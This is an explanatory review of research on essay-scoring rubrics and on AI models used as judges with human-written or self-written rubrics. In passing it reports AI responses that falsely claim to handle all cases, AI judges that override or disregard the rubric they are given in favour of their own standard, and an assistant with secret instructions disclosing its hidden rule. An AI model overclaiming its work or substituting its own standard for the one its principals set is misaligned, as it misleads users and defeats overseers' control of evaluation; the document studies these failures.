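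### How one impression colors every criterion

A rater who scores an essay on five criteria may let one overall impression shape all five scores. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this effect in ratings of people in 1920 and called it a halo. A marker who likes the idea of counting bus passengers might give the food-waste essay 5 for organization, 3 for grammar and 4 for vocabulary, with a total of 19 across the five criteria. A marker irritated by the sentence fragment might give it 3, 3, 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 10.

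Halo effects are hard to measure because good writers are often good at several things. If an essay scores well on both organization and vocabulary, the rater may have been swayed by a general impression, or the essay may deserve both scores.

Lai and colleagues used 2,000 student essays and groups of 40 raters to compare scoring one quality with scoring several. One group scored only the development of ideas, another only organization, a third only voice, and a fourth only conventions such as spelling and grammar. A fifth group scored all four. Raters who score only organization can't adjust that score to match their scores for other qualities, so correlations between the first four groups' scores give an estimate of how closely the qualities are actually related.

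Correlations between scores for the four qualities ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 when different people scored each quality, and from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same people scored all four. The correlation between ideas and organization rose from 0.56 to 0.73. Because the essays were the same, the increase most likely comes from each rater's impression of an essay affecting several of its scores. Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random, and the groups differed in age, but the raters had the same kind of training and met the same qualifying standard.

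Scoring all four qualities also made raters agree slightly less on each one. For voice, the scores of two raters who judged only that quality correlated at 0.47, compared with 0.39 for two raters who judged all four. The other three qualities showed the same pattern. Giving each quality to a different rater therefore has two advantages, but it takes four readings of every essay instead of one.

Even without a halo effect, the four scores contained less information than four independent scores would. Lai and colleagues could distinguish at most two underlying qualities, conventions and general writing ability, and these still correlated at 0.85 after accounting for measurement error. If ten criteria overlap this much, adding an eleventh may give the examiner almost no new information.

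Raters often form an overall impression before they score the separate features, as nine of the 12 in Liu's study said they did. The center encourages this and expects raters to adjust their feature scores to match that impression. The adjustment keeps the scores consistent with one another, but it also means that the feature scores cannot serve as a check on the impression.

Scoring each criterion separately can still draw a rater's attention to strengths or weaknesses they missed when judging the essay as a whole. Han and Huang describe a 1995 study by Russikoff in which raters scored second-language students' essays holistically and concentrated on the language. When they later scored the same essays by criterion, they were surprised at how strong the content and organization were. A criterion-by-criterion rubric can therefore correct a first impression, as long as the rater looks at the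 essay again instead of choosing scores that fit that impression.

### Does experience change which method works better?

An experienced marker may already do mentally what an analytic rubric sets out. If so, scoring each criterion separately should help novices more than experienced raters, and could even hinder the experienced ones, as expertise reversal would predict. Very few researchers have tested this by having both groups score the same essays both by criterion and overall, then checking whether the difference between the methods changes with experience.

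Barkaoui did much of the relevant work. In a 2008 study that Han and Huang summarize, about 60 raters, roughly half of them novices, each marked 24 essays by second-language students. Raters agreed with each other more when they gave overall scores. Scoring each criterion separately made individual raters more consistent with themselves, especially the novices. In a later study, 11 novices and 14 experienced raters thought aloud as they marked 12 essays. The choice of scale affected how the novices worked more than how the experienced raters did.

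These results are consistent with structure mattering less as raters gain experience. They do not show a reversal, in which separate scoring would make experienced raters less accurate. The think-aloud study in particular is about how people mark, and a change in method can make the marks better, worse or no different.

Experience can also change the standard that raters apply. *Do ESL Essay Raters' Evaluation Criteria Change With Experience?* (Barkaoui, 2010) compared the overall scores of 31 experienced raters and 29 novices. Han and Huang report that both groups cared most about how well an essay communicated, but novices were more lenient and gave more weight to the argument, while experienced raters were harder on grammatical errors. The food-waste essay would probably do better with the novices. The examination board has to decide whether it should, and raters don't learn what the board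 wants just by marking for years.

*Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026) compared holistic and analytic marking of undergraduate essays in a four-year project. Two assessors independently marked each essay, using holistic descriptors for 212 essays and analytic ones for 62. With both methods, they gave every essay an overall score and a set of criterion scores. Marks did not differ significantly between the two methods, whatever the assessor's experience. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the student's final grade.

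The design makes a difference between the methods hard to detect. Each assessor gave both kinds of score to the same essay, so one impression could have determined both. The final grade is also an imperfect reference. If it leaned toward the more experienced assessor's mark, some of that assessor's agreement with it was automatic. The study is good evidence that changing the form of a rubric will not make a new marker grade like an experienced one, but it is weaker evidence that the form makes no difference.

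Other studies suggest that experience doesn't reliably improve marking. *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* analyzed 6,300 judgments by 315 trainee English teachers in Germany and Switzerland. Trainees who reported more experience of assessing texts tended to be less accurate, while those who spent more time and switched more often between essays to compare them were more accurate. Because all were trainees, their experience differed little, and the result may not apply to people who have marked for decades.

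In *How does professional training and teaching experience affect writing assessment?* (2025), 146 student teachers, beginning teachers and experienced teachers assessed one child's composition with a criterion-by-criterion rubric and an overall rubric. Their scores for spelling and text structure varied with their training and experience. Their overall scores showed no effect of experience on its own, although experience and training interacted. One composition is too little to show which raters were right, but the result suggests that overall scores can hide disagreements about individual criteria.

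Park and Yan (2019), in *An investigation into rater performance with a holistic scale*, come closest to showing that structure helps skilled raters. Nine certified raters used a holistic scale to mark 152 essays for an English placement test. They were fairly consistent individually but did not agree well with one another. The researchers then broke the scale down into yes/no items. When the same raters used these items on 200 essays, their agreement and consistency improved a great deal. The raters also found the work easier, because the items helped them break down the scale's descriptions.

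Cognitive load theory predicts that redundant guidance would make the task harder for these raters, but the items may not have been redundant. The raters knew what good writing looks like, but they may not have known how to apply a holistic description to an essay that matched only part of it. The yes/no items settled some of those cases. Some of the improvement might also be due to the practice the raters had gained by the second phase. The study had no novice group, so it cannot show whether experienced raters gain more or less than others.

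### Can a list of criteria capture quality?

The Australian education researcher Royce Sadler has a more basic objection to analytic scoring. He argues that no list of criteria drawn up in advance can fully capture the quality of complex work. An experienced examiner may recognize that a piece of work is good before being able to explain why. Some of the reasons are relevant only to that particular work, so a rubric's designer could not have anticipated them all.

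Suppose another student writes the food-waste essay as a letter of complaint from an uneaten sandwich. The letter is funny and persuasive but never states its thesis. The Taiwanese rubric has no points for wit, and a strict rater would deduct content marks for the missing thesis. Adding "originality" to the rubric would help this student but might reward the next one for a joke that gets in the way of the argument. Ellison similarly points out that analytic rubrics depend on their designers being able to describe every way to succeed or fail. Sadler and other critics also worry that students who know the criteria will write to satisfy them and take fewer risks.

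The best reply to this is that nobody can check or contest a criterion that exists only in the examiner's head. If the sandwich letter gets a low mark for "overall quality", neither the student who wrote it nor a second examiner can tell whether the first examiner disliked the missing thesis, the humor or something about the student. A written criterion may be bad, but people can at least see it, argue about it and change it.

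Unstated criteria can include prejudice. ASCD's *Can Rubrics Reduce Grading Bias?* describes an experiment by David Quinn in which teachers read one of two versions of the same second-grader's story. The child's brother was called Dashawn in one and Connor in the other, to suggest that the writer was Black or white. When teachers rated the story only as below, at or above grade level, those who read about Dashawn were 4.7 percentage points less likely to say it was at grade level. The difference nearly disappeared when teachers used a scoring rubric.

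Quinn's rubric was more specific than the grade-level question, so the experiment supports clear criteria more than separate scores. A holistic scale with equally clear descriptions might have worked as well. The result also concerns fairness between writers, and a rubric could treat Dashawn's brother and Connor's brother equally while scoring both too low.

A rubric can allow for unexpected qualities without hiding them. Ellison describes "single-point" rubrics, which state the required level for each goal and leave space for comments. An examiner who admired the sandwich letter could use that space to write that the humor made the argument persuasive, and a colleague could agree or object. If the same comment kept appearing, the examination board could add a criterion. This answers much of Sadler's objection, although someone still has to decide how many points an unlisted quality should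 earn.

Sadler's argument is about what examiners notice. It does not show that they weigh all of it well, and the Swedish teachers seem to have differed in how they weighed what they noticed.

### Formulas and expert judgment

Psychologists have studied this weighing-up for decades, mostly in medicine, mental health and personnel selection. Paul Meehl's 1954 book compared two ways of making a prediction from the same information. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts of a case and reaches a conclusion. In mechanical or statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines the facts. For example, to predict whether a patient will relapse, a psychologist could form an opinion from an interview rating, a test score and the number of past episodes, or could multiply each by a set weight and add up the results.

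Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 comparisons of this kind and found that the formula almost always equaled or beat the experts. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%, and the two were close in the rest.

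A formula that often ties with an expert is still useful because it is usually faster and cheaper. The formulas' advantage also did not depend on how much experience the experts had. These results are the strongest evidence in the human-judgment research covered here that structure can help people who know their subject well.

Experts are still needed, because a formula cannot interview a patient or decide that an essay's content deserves 5 out of 5. People are good at collecting this kind of information but less good at combining it. With an analytic rubric and a fixed rule for the total, the examiner therefore only rates each criterion, and the rule combines the ratings into a grade.

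#### Why a simple rule does so well

Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that statisticians often don't need to choose a formula's weights carefully for it to predict better than experts do. Equal weights can be enough if the formula includes the right factors and counts each in the right direction.

The food-waste essay shows why the exact weights often matter little. Under the Taiwanese rubric it gets 16 out of 20. Han and Huang's analytic scale raises the weight of grammar from 20% to 30% and also changes the others. With those weights, the essay gets about 15.5 if the vocabulary score counts as style, and with equal weights it gets 16.2. Most of its scores are fairly high, so any moderate set of weights gives a similar total. The raters who gave it 13 and 18 let one feature dominate.

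Consistency matters more. An expert's overall judgment y can be written as

y = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ + e

where the cⱼ are the expert's ratings on each criterion, the wⱼ are the weights the expert usually gives them, and e is whatever makes this particular judgment depart from the usual pattern. The expert may be tired, or may have just read a brilliant essay that makes the next one look worse. A formula with the same weights gives the same total without e.

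If e has nothing to do with the outcome or with the ratings, it can only make the predictions worse. Call the formula's total m. Then

correlation of y with the outcome = correlation of m with the outcome × (standard deviation of m / standard deviation of y)

Suppose m correlates with the outcome at 0.50, and e accounts for 36% of the variance in the expert's judgments. The standard deviation of m is then the square root of 0.64, or 0.8, times that of the judgments, so the judgments correlate with the outcome at only 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40. This explains a finding that Dawes discussed, that a formula fitted to an expert's past judgments can predict better than the expert. The formula can do this without any added knowledge because it applies the expert's own policy the same way every time.

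#### When the expert should overrule the formula

The argument fails when e contains real information. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts, correctly in most weeks, that a certain man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury will keep him at home and broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

A single fact can sometimes override an essay's scores on individual features. An essay copied from the internet, for example, may deserve full marks on every feature and still have to fail. Rubric designers can write a rule for such a fact if they foresee it. Under the Taiwanese rubric, an essay that gets 0 for content because it has nothing to do with the assigned topic also gets 0 for the other four features, however good its grammar is.

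Other exceptions will be unforeseen, so examiners need some power to overrule the total, but they may use it too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula tend to find too many exceptions. An examiner who dislikes a total can nearly always find something special about the essay. Requiring a written reason for each change, and checking later whether the changes improved the marks, would limit overuse while still allowing for exceptions.

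#### From predictions to grades

Most of this research concerns outcomes that can be checked later, such as whether a patient relapsed. An essay has no such outcome to show whether 13 or 16 was the right mark. If an examination board defines the standard as the overall opinion of its senior examiners, a formula can at best approximate that opinion, and omitting the unlisted qualities Sadler describes will cause real errors. If the board instead defines the standard as a set of weighted criteria, the formula is correct by definition as long as the ratings are. The advantage of formulas applies most directly when an essay is meant to predict something that can be checked later, such as whether a student will cope with university courses taught in English.

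The essay studies also rarely test a fixed rule for combining scores on its own. The Swedish teachers chose their final grades themselves, with their earlier grades in view. Liu's study added up the analytic raters' scores, and those raters agreed slightly less than the holistic raters. Adding up scores removes inconsistency in the weights, but it cannot correct inconsistent ratings or a halo effect that influenced all of them.

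Expertise reversal and the research on formulas therefore lead to different predictions about experts. Instruction should become less useful as people learn what it says, so an examiner with 20 years' experience may not need a paragraph on what good organization looks like. A fixed rule for combining scores can still be useful to that examiner because it removes inconsistency rather than teaching anything. In Grove and colleagues' data, experienced judges needed that consistency as much as anyone.

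The rule would not help an examiner who always applied the right weights, because e would be zero and the overall mark would equal the total. It would do harm if the examiner's overall mark reflected something true about the essay that the separate scores all missed. For AI judges too, the value of a combining rule should depend on how much they know, how consistently they weigh the criteria, and how much the criteria leave out.

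## Rubrics written by people and rubrics written by the judge

A rubric written by the people whose judgment an AI judge is supposed to match can add information about their standard. An examination board's rubric, for example, records decisions that markers could not have worked out from the essays, such as how many points grammar is worth. An AI judge that writes its own rubric has only the task and what it learned in training, so its rubric can only organize information it already has.

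Information theory gives this an exact form. Let S be the client's standard, T the task, J the judge, and R a rubric that J writes after reading T. Then

I(S; R | T, J) = 0

The left side measures how much R reveals about S to someone who already has the task and the judge. It is zero because J wrote R with no other contact with the client. It can be greater than zero if the client writes R.

Organizing can still help, as it did the cardiology fellows, because the judge may write down a check that it would otherwise have skipped.

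### Seven judges, three conditions

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same judges both kinds of rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses to requests about coding, science, safety and everyday matters. For each pair, the judge had to pick the response that people had preferred, so guessing would get half right.

These pairs were hard to judge. In many of them, the response that people rejected looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. Other requests had unstated requirements. For example, someone who wants blockchain explained to their grandparents may not think to ask for an answer without jargon.

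For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes/no questions that a good response should satisfy, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six questions. The annotators saw the request but neither response, so they could not tailor the questions to the winner.

Each judge then judged each pair of responses under three conditions. Without a rubric, it named the better response with no written reasoning. With its own rubric, it wrote criteria from the request and then checked both responses against them. With the human rubric, it used the criteria people had written instead. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right. The last column is the gain from the human rubric divided by the judge's error rate without a rubric.

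| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own | Gain from human | Share of errors removed by human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 19.0 | 46.1 | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 6.5 | 33.2 | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 3.1 | 31.4 | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 4.4 | 32.7 | 68% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 1.6 | 28.9 | 66% |
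| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 2.4 | 27.3 | 63% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 3.1 | 25.2 | 59% |

Rubrics written by the judges themselves added 19.0 and 6.5 points for the two judges with the lowest baselines, but only 1.6 to 4.4 points for the other five. Taken alone, these figures suggest that more capable judges gain less from the rubrics they write.

Human rubrics added at least 25 points for every judge. Judges with higher baselines gained fewer points, but they also had fewer errors to remove. The rubrics removed 56% to 75% of each judge's errors, and this share did not clearly fall as the baseline rose. It was lowest for GPT-4o-mini, one of the weakest judges.

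With human rubrics, six of the seven judges performed about equally well, scoring between 82.5% and 85.3%. Before they had the rubrics, their scores ranged over more than 18 points.

Extra computation did not make up for the lack of a human rubric. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% when it generated more rubrics of its own for each request. It reached 75.4% with two questions drawn at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with eight.

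### A request that nobody could fulfill

One user in the benchmark asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to the format of another database, MongoDB, and "to handle all the cases". The annotators considered that unrealistic. One response offered a partial converter that claimed to handle everything. The other said that full coverage was infeasible and offered a converter for a limited set of queries. The human rubric and a model-written one gave opposite verdicts:

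| | Human rubric | Model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Admits that "all cases" is unrealistic; states which queries it supports; implements those | Uses particular libraries and a particular design pattern; handles all cases |
| Partial converter that claims to be complete | Fail | Pass |
| Limited converter that states its limits | Pass | Fail |

The model that wrote this rubric treated "all the cases" as a requirement, though a capable model could probably explain, if asked, why a short program won't convert every query. The rubric also required libraries that the user had never mentioned. This kind of excess strictness is common in generated checklists.

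The human rubric also settles a question of preference. A programmer who wants a rough prototype might prefer the overconfident converter and fix it later. The annotators decided that honesty about limits comes first, and a judge cannot infer that decision from the request.

### Where the judges' own rubrics fall short

Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria models wrote using five rubric-writing methods with criteria written by people. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. An unmatched criterion isn't always bad, since the annotators kept their lists short. But a rubric that misses half of what people care about can easily favor the wrong response.

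Models do much better with general qualities of writing. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked five models to propose criteria for tasks such as conversation and summarizing news. Without examples, at least 80% of GPT-4o's distinct criteria matched a human criterion on each of four datasets. On summaries of biomedical papers, the figure was only 50% for Llama and 33% for Qwen. Each model proposed about six criteria per dataset, so these percentages are coarse.

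The two studies are compatible. A model has read many discussions of what makes a summary coherent, so it can reproduce that standard without help. It has no similar source for what a particular user wants but doesn't state.

The *RubricBench* results by subject also support this. Replacing Gemini-3-Flash's own rubrics with human ones raised its accuracy by 11 points on instruction following, where most of the requirements are in the request. The gain was 19 points in science and mathematics, 28 in general chat and 29 in coding. On safety it was 66 points, from 25.3% to 91.3%. Whether an assistant should refuse a risky request depends heavily on its operator's policy, which is rarely in the request. The safety result comes from only about 80 pairs, but even a large error in it would leave a wide gap.

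### Would the gains hold up on ordinary work?

Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead judges. They included misleadingly polished responses and kept pairs on which AI judges' reasoning contained at least two distinct fallacies. Without a rubric, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini did worse than guessing, as one would expect if the pairs were misleading. A benchmark built this way leaves far more room for improvement than ordinary grading does.

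The baseline was also weak, because the judge had to answer without written reasoning. A judge with its own rubric wrote out criteria and checks before it chose, so some of its gain may come from thinking for longer. That could also explain some of the gain from human rubrics.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, ran a new set of judges on the same pairs and did not reproduce the apparent trend in self-generated rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric, 16 points higher than in the original study, and 51.8% with its own rubrics. Averaged over five judges, accuracy was 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with a self-generated one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 56.5% to 64.4%, while Qwen3.5-397B fell from 63.7% to 57.6%. GPT-5.4, which they tested separately, went from 61.1% to 60.3%, a change well within sampling error.

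Whether judges do better or worse with their own rubrics seems to vary from model to model, with no clear link to capability. The two judges with the highest baselines, Qwen and GPT-5.4, both did worse, but so did GPT-4o-mini, which is much weaker than either and lost more than GPT-5.4 did.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, human-written rubrics still raised accuracy from 55.2% to 83.1%, removing 62% of the errors. This confirms the original result with a different baseline, although the pairs and rubrics were the same.

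Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B on three more conventional benchmarks, where it averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself. On a set of ordinary chat responses, using its own rubrics lowered its score from 96.1% to 80.7%.

So the same judge gained 3.8 points from its own rubrics on the hard pairs and lost 8.5 on the easier ones. Suppose a self-generated rubric corrects a share a of the judge's wrong verdicts and spoils a share b of its right ones, wherever it is used. Then

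44.8a − 55.2b = 3.8 on *RubricBench*

13.0a − 87.0b = −8.5 on the other benchmarks

These equations give a ≈ 0.25 and b ≈ 0.14, so the rubrics would correct a quarter of the wrong verdicts and spoil one in seven of the right ones. They would do harm at baselines above about 65%. This is only an illustration, because two results always fit two unknowns, and the real shares surely differ between benchmarks. It still shows how the same rubrics can help on difficult work and hurt on easy work without any change in the judge. As in the earlier example of guidance that spoils some right verdicts, the harm could grow as judges improve.

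A separate concern is that people supplied both the rubrics and the preferences that decided which response was right. The annotators who wrote the rubrics never saw the responses, but they may have shared much the same idea of a good answer with the people who chose the winners. If an overseer wants the judge to match those people, a rubric is meant to pass on that idea. But the gains of 25 to 46 points then measure agreement with one group's standard, and don't show that the judge became better at finding the truth.

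### Machine-written rubrics that learn from human choices

A rubric can reflect people's judgments without a person writing it. Sun and colleagues had a model study about 37,000 examples in which people had chosen between responses and write criteria that distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one. They then weighted the criteria so that the results matched people's choices. For each new request, the system selects six of these criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on *RubricBench* with them, nearly the same as the 83.1% it scored with the human rubrics.

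A machine wrote all of these criteria, so a rubric doesn't need a human author to be useful. The information about human preferences came from the choices. Much of that information seems to be in the weights, since accuracy fell to 64.3% when the researchers weighted all six criteria equally. Dawes found equal weights good enough for many predictions, but here it mattered which criterion came first.

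The training examples came from one of the collections that supplied pairs to *RubricBench*. The researchers removed examples with overlapping text, but both sets may still reflect the same people's tastes. A client with different tastes would need different examples. On the easier benchmarks, the learned criteria raised the judge's average only from 87.0% to 87.2%, which suggests even very good rubrics add little where the judge already agrees with people.

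Rubrics written by people also sometimes favor the wrong reply. In one case, a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness, so it favored a long reply that covered topics the user had not asked for. The learned criteria favored the short reply, which people had also preferred. Across the benchmark, the two kinds of rubric led to different results on 27% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those.

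### Good and bad rubrics from the same model

An average gain near zero could mean that a judge's own rubrics have little effect on it, or that good and bad ones cancel out. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities by measuring how much a self-generated rubric changed the probability that a judge gave to the right response. In the two 8-billion-parameter judges it tested, Tulu3 and Qwen3, most rubrics barely changed that probability.

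The researchers then had each judge model write five rubrics per item, and GPT-5 rated their quality. On 300 items that had at least one good and one poor rubric, the judges' accuracy was:

| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Rubrics clearly affect both judges, which score more than 10 points lower with a poor one. But GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the right response from the wrong one, so the differences in the table are larger than what anyone could gain by choosing rubrics without knowing the right answer.

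Kawabata and Sugawara then trained judges to decide whether a rubric was trustworthy and disregard it if it wasn't. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary Qwen3 judge's score fell from 73% to 52%, while the trained judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. The ability to disregard a rubric can therefore be useful in a judge, at least when no client has endorsed the rubric.

A model that writes a rubric without seeing any responses may also include criteria on which the responses don't differ. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* reports that rubrics written from the question alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. When the model read eight sample responses before writing the rubric, GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.8%. The samples show where answers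 to the question tend to differ, though they don't show what a client wants.

On a second benchmark, made of people's preferences in ordinary conversations, the samples helped less. GPT-4o scored 67.1% without a rubric, 55.2% with rubrics written from the prompt alone and 64.7% with rubrics written after reading samples. This fits the idea that samples can show how responses differ but not which differences people care about. But Llama-3.1-405B scored slightly lower with its own rubrics than with none on both benchmarks, even when it had seen samples.

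### Why smaller judges sometimes gain more

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues reported in *Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025) that rubrics help small judges most. They paired medical answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions, and judges of several sizes scored each answer from 1 to 10. A rubric for the specific question made every judge better at preferring the approved answer and narrowed the gap between the smallest judges and the larger ones.

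A stronger model wrote these rubrics using a reference answer. They contained medical facts, which gave a small judge knowledge that a large one may already have had. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less but were still better than no rubric. The reference answer may also have resembled the approved answer in the pair. If so, the rubric partly described the response the judge was supposed to prefer.

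The larger judges also had fewer errors to remove, so they were likely to gain fewer points in any case. In the *C2* experiments, comparing the share of errors removed roughly corrects for this. When Qwen3-32B, a larger model, wrote the rubrics, Tulu3-8B's average over four benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 70.4%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 74.7% to 78.4%. The rubrics therefore removed 34% of the weaker judge's errors but only 15% of the stronger one's.

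With human rubrics on *RubricBench*, the share of errors removed showed no such decline. Two judges are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect this contrast if a stronger model's rubric mainly supplies subject knowledge, which a more capable judge may no longer need, while a client's rubric mainly supplies the standard to judge by. None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which might guess more of an ordinary person's standard than GPT-5.1 or Gemini-3-Pro could.

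### Do judges follow the rubrics they receive?

A rubric affects a judge's accuracy only if the judge follows it. The large gains on *RubricBench* mean that strong judges follow human rubrics much of the time, but they still got about 15% of pairs wrong with these rubrics. Some of those errors may reflect debatable preferences. In others, the judge read the rubric correctly but didn't apply it.

One user wanted a complete replacement for a function that places planets in a program. One response supplied the whole function and the other only a patch. The judge noted that the patch failed the rubric's requirement for complete code, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. The annotators considered complete code mandatory, while the judge treated it as one merit among several.

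Other failures that Zhang and colleagues list come partly from the rubric. In one, both responses broke a requirement to name a real professional quarterback, and the judge chose the one that met more of the remaining items. Judges are more likely to count items this way when a checklist has no weights. In another, both responses satisfied every item and the rubric had no rule for ties, so the judge had to use a criterion of its own, about healthy hydration.

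#### Applying one item at a time

Peng and colleagues tested one criterion at a time, so the judges didn't have to combine several. Their best judge matched the human annotators on research reports and came within about a point of them on coding transcripts. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 51.6 on research reports, where random answers would score 50. A good rubric barely helps a judge that weak, because the judge can't apply it.

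Better judges often make subtler errors. In one of Peng's examples, condensed from a real case, an assistant with secret instructions refuses to reveal a password-like key but names the secret rule behind its refusal. For the rubric item, the judge had to decide whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions. It wrongly answered yes, apparently because the refusal itself was proper.

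Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, collected 1,452 hard items on which several AI judges had disagreed twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 55.7% on these items and GPT-4o had 56.0%, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.1 reached 72.3%, Gemini-3-Pro 83.0% and OpenAI's o3 84.8%.

AI judges set the reference labels, so these figures need some care. For the hard cases, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each reviewed the earlier arguments, and the researchers kept an item only if the two agreed. That makes o3's first place unsurprising. When people checked 160 labels from across the benchmark, they agreed with 85% of them, so a judge could lose points for a correct answer.

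The difference between the two studies probably comes more from the items than from the judges. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective or impossible to verify, while Pan and colleagues selected cases that had already caused disagreement. Strong judges can follow a clear criterion, and many of their remaining errors may come from criteria that careful people would also dispute.

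#### Changing the rubric to see whether the verdict changes

A more direct way to test whether a judge follows a rubric is to change only the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed medical criteria so that responses that had passed should now fail, and vice versa. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for those from another. A second small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites. The researchers say that model capacity is not the problem, but results from a single small judge cannot establish that.

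Larger judges also make this kind of error. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered the levels of a rubric but kept their descriptions, so that a low number could mean good work. A judge that relied on the descriptions would put each output at the same level as before. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement between the two versions was no higher than the judge's agreement with itself on repeated runs, and in many it was lower. Judges seem inclined to give high numbers to good work, whatever the rubric's numbers mean.

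The best-known claim that a strong judge ignores its rubric comes from university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 AI-written proofs and had experts grade them. GPT-5.2 Pro then graded the proofs with two rubrics. The expert rubric allowed any sound argument and let the writer skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric penalized proofs that used advanced theorems without deriving them, as a lecturer might when grading an introductory class.

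The change barely affected the judge's agreement with the experts. The correlation was 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric, and the average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that the model's own standard for correct mathematics largely overrides the instructions.

That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because the experts graded only with the expert rubric. A judge that followed the course rubric perfectly should have agreed with them less, since it would have enforced rules that they did not. And if few proofs broke those rules, its scores would hardly have changed.

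The AI judges' average scores fell under the course rubric, from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and from 0.883 to 0.866 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If the penalty for using a theorem without deriving it were 0.5, full enforcement would produce these drops with about 6% of Gemini's proofs and 3% of Claude's breaking the rule. A judge that took a few hundredths off many more proofs would produce the same averages. Gonzalez and colleagues believe underived theorems were common, which would make the small drop a sign that the judges did not fully enforce the rule. To test this, experts would have to mark which proofs break the rule and then check whether the judge penalizes them.

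A rubric can state that a proof must have no gaps, but the judge still has to find them, and the study has clearer evidence of this other limit. GPT-5.2 Pro was the judge closest to the experts overall, yet it passed 38% of the proofs they failed.

#### An early result that still makes sense

The idea that strong judges need little instruction goes back to at least 2024, when *Evaluating the Evaluator*, by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, compared prompts of increasing detail on eight sets of texts that people had already scored. One prompt only asked for a quality score. Another added the name of a criterion, such as coherence, and the most detailed one also defined the criterion and described each score level.

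Naming the criterion raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human scores from 0.414 to 0.468, and the full rubric raised it only to 0.469. With the full rubric, the correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.352 for Llama3-8B, a much smaller judge, but fell from 0.367 to 0.334 for Phi3-Medium. A reader at the time could reasonably have concluded that rubrics were becoming less useful for the best models.

GPT-4-Turbo's small gain is better explained by the content of its rubrics than by the model being too capable to need them, since most of the judges that gained 25 points or more on *RubricBench* are far stronger. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's rubrics described familiar qualities such as fluency and relevance, which the model already understood from their names. Averaged over the judges, the full rubric helped most on two sets of stories that people had scored for less common qualities such as surprise.

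An AI judge can follow a rubric exactly and still disagree with people who use the same rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares AI judges with human raters on several rubrics, including one for essays by people learning English. The judges agreed most with the raters when a score level described something visible in the text. They agreed less when the level's meaning depended on a convention, such as comparing each essay with other learners' essays rather than with fluent English. The strongest judges erred in the same direction as the rest. Unwritten conventions might explain this pattern, but so might shared habits from training or a reluctance to give top scores. If an unwritten convention is the cause, reading the rubric more carefully will not bring a judge closer to the raters until someone writes the convention down.

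## How added checklist items make a judge too strict

Each item added to a checklist gives a judge another chance to reject good work. Suppose an output has to pass all ten items on a list, and each item wrongly fails 5% of good outputs. If the items make their mistakes independently, the share of good work that passes is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The judge rejects about four in ten good outputs, even though every item looks accurate when tested alone. For the judge to pass 95% of good outputs, each item could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of them.

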